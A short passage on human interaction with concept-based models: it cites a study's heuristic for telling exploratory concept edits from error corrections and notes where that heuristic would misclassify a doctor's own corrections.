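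Some of those edits may not be errors, because people also change a concept to see what happens. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* tries to separate such edits from corrections by classing an edit as a "feature adjustment" if a participant changes the same concept more than once for one input, or sets it to a value between 0.1 and 0.9. Software could use the same signs to guess when a user is exploring, and then keep the other concepts fixed. The guess would sometimes be wrong, because a doctor who corrects her own slip also changes the same concept twice.
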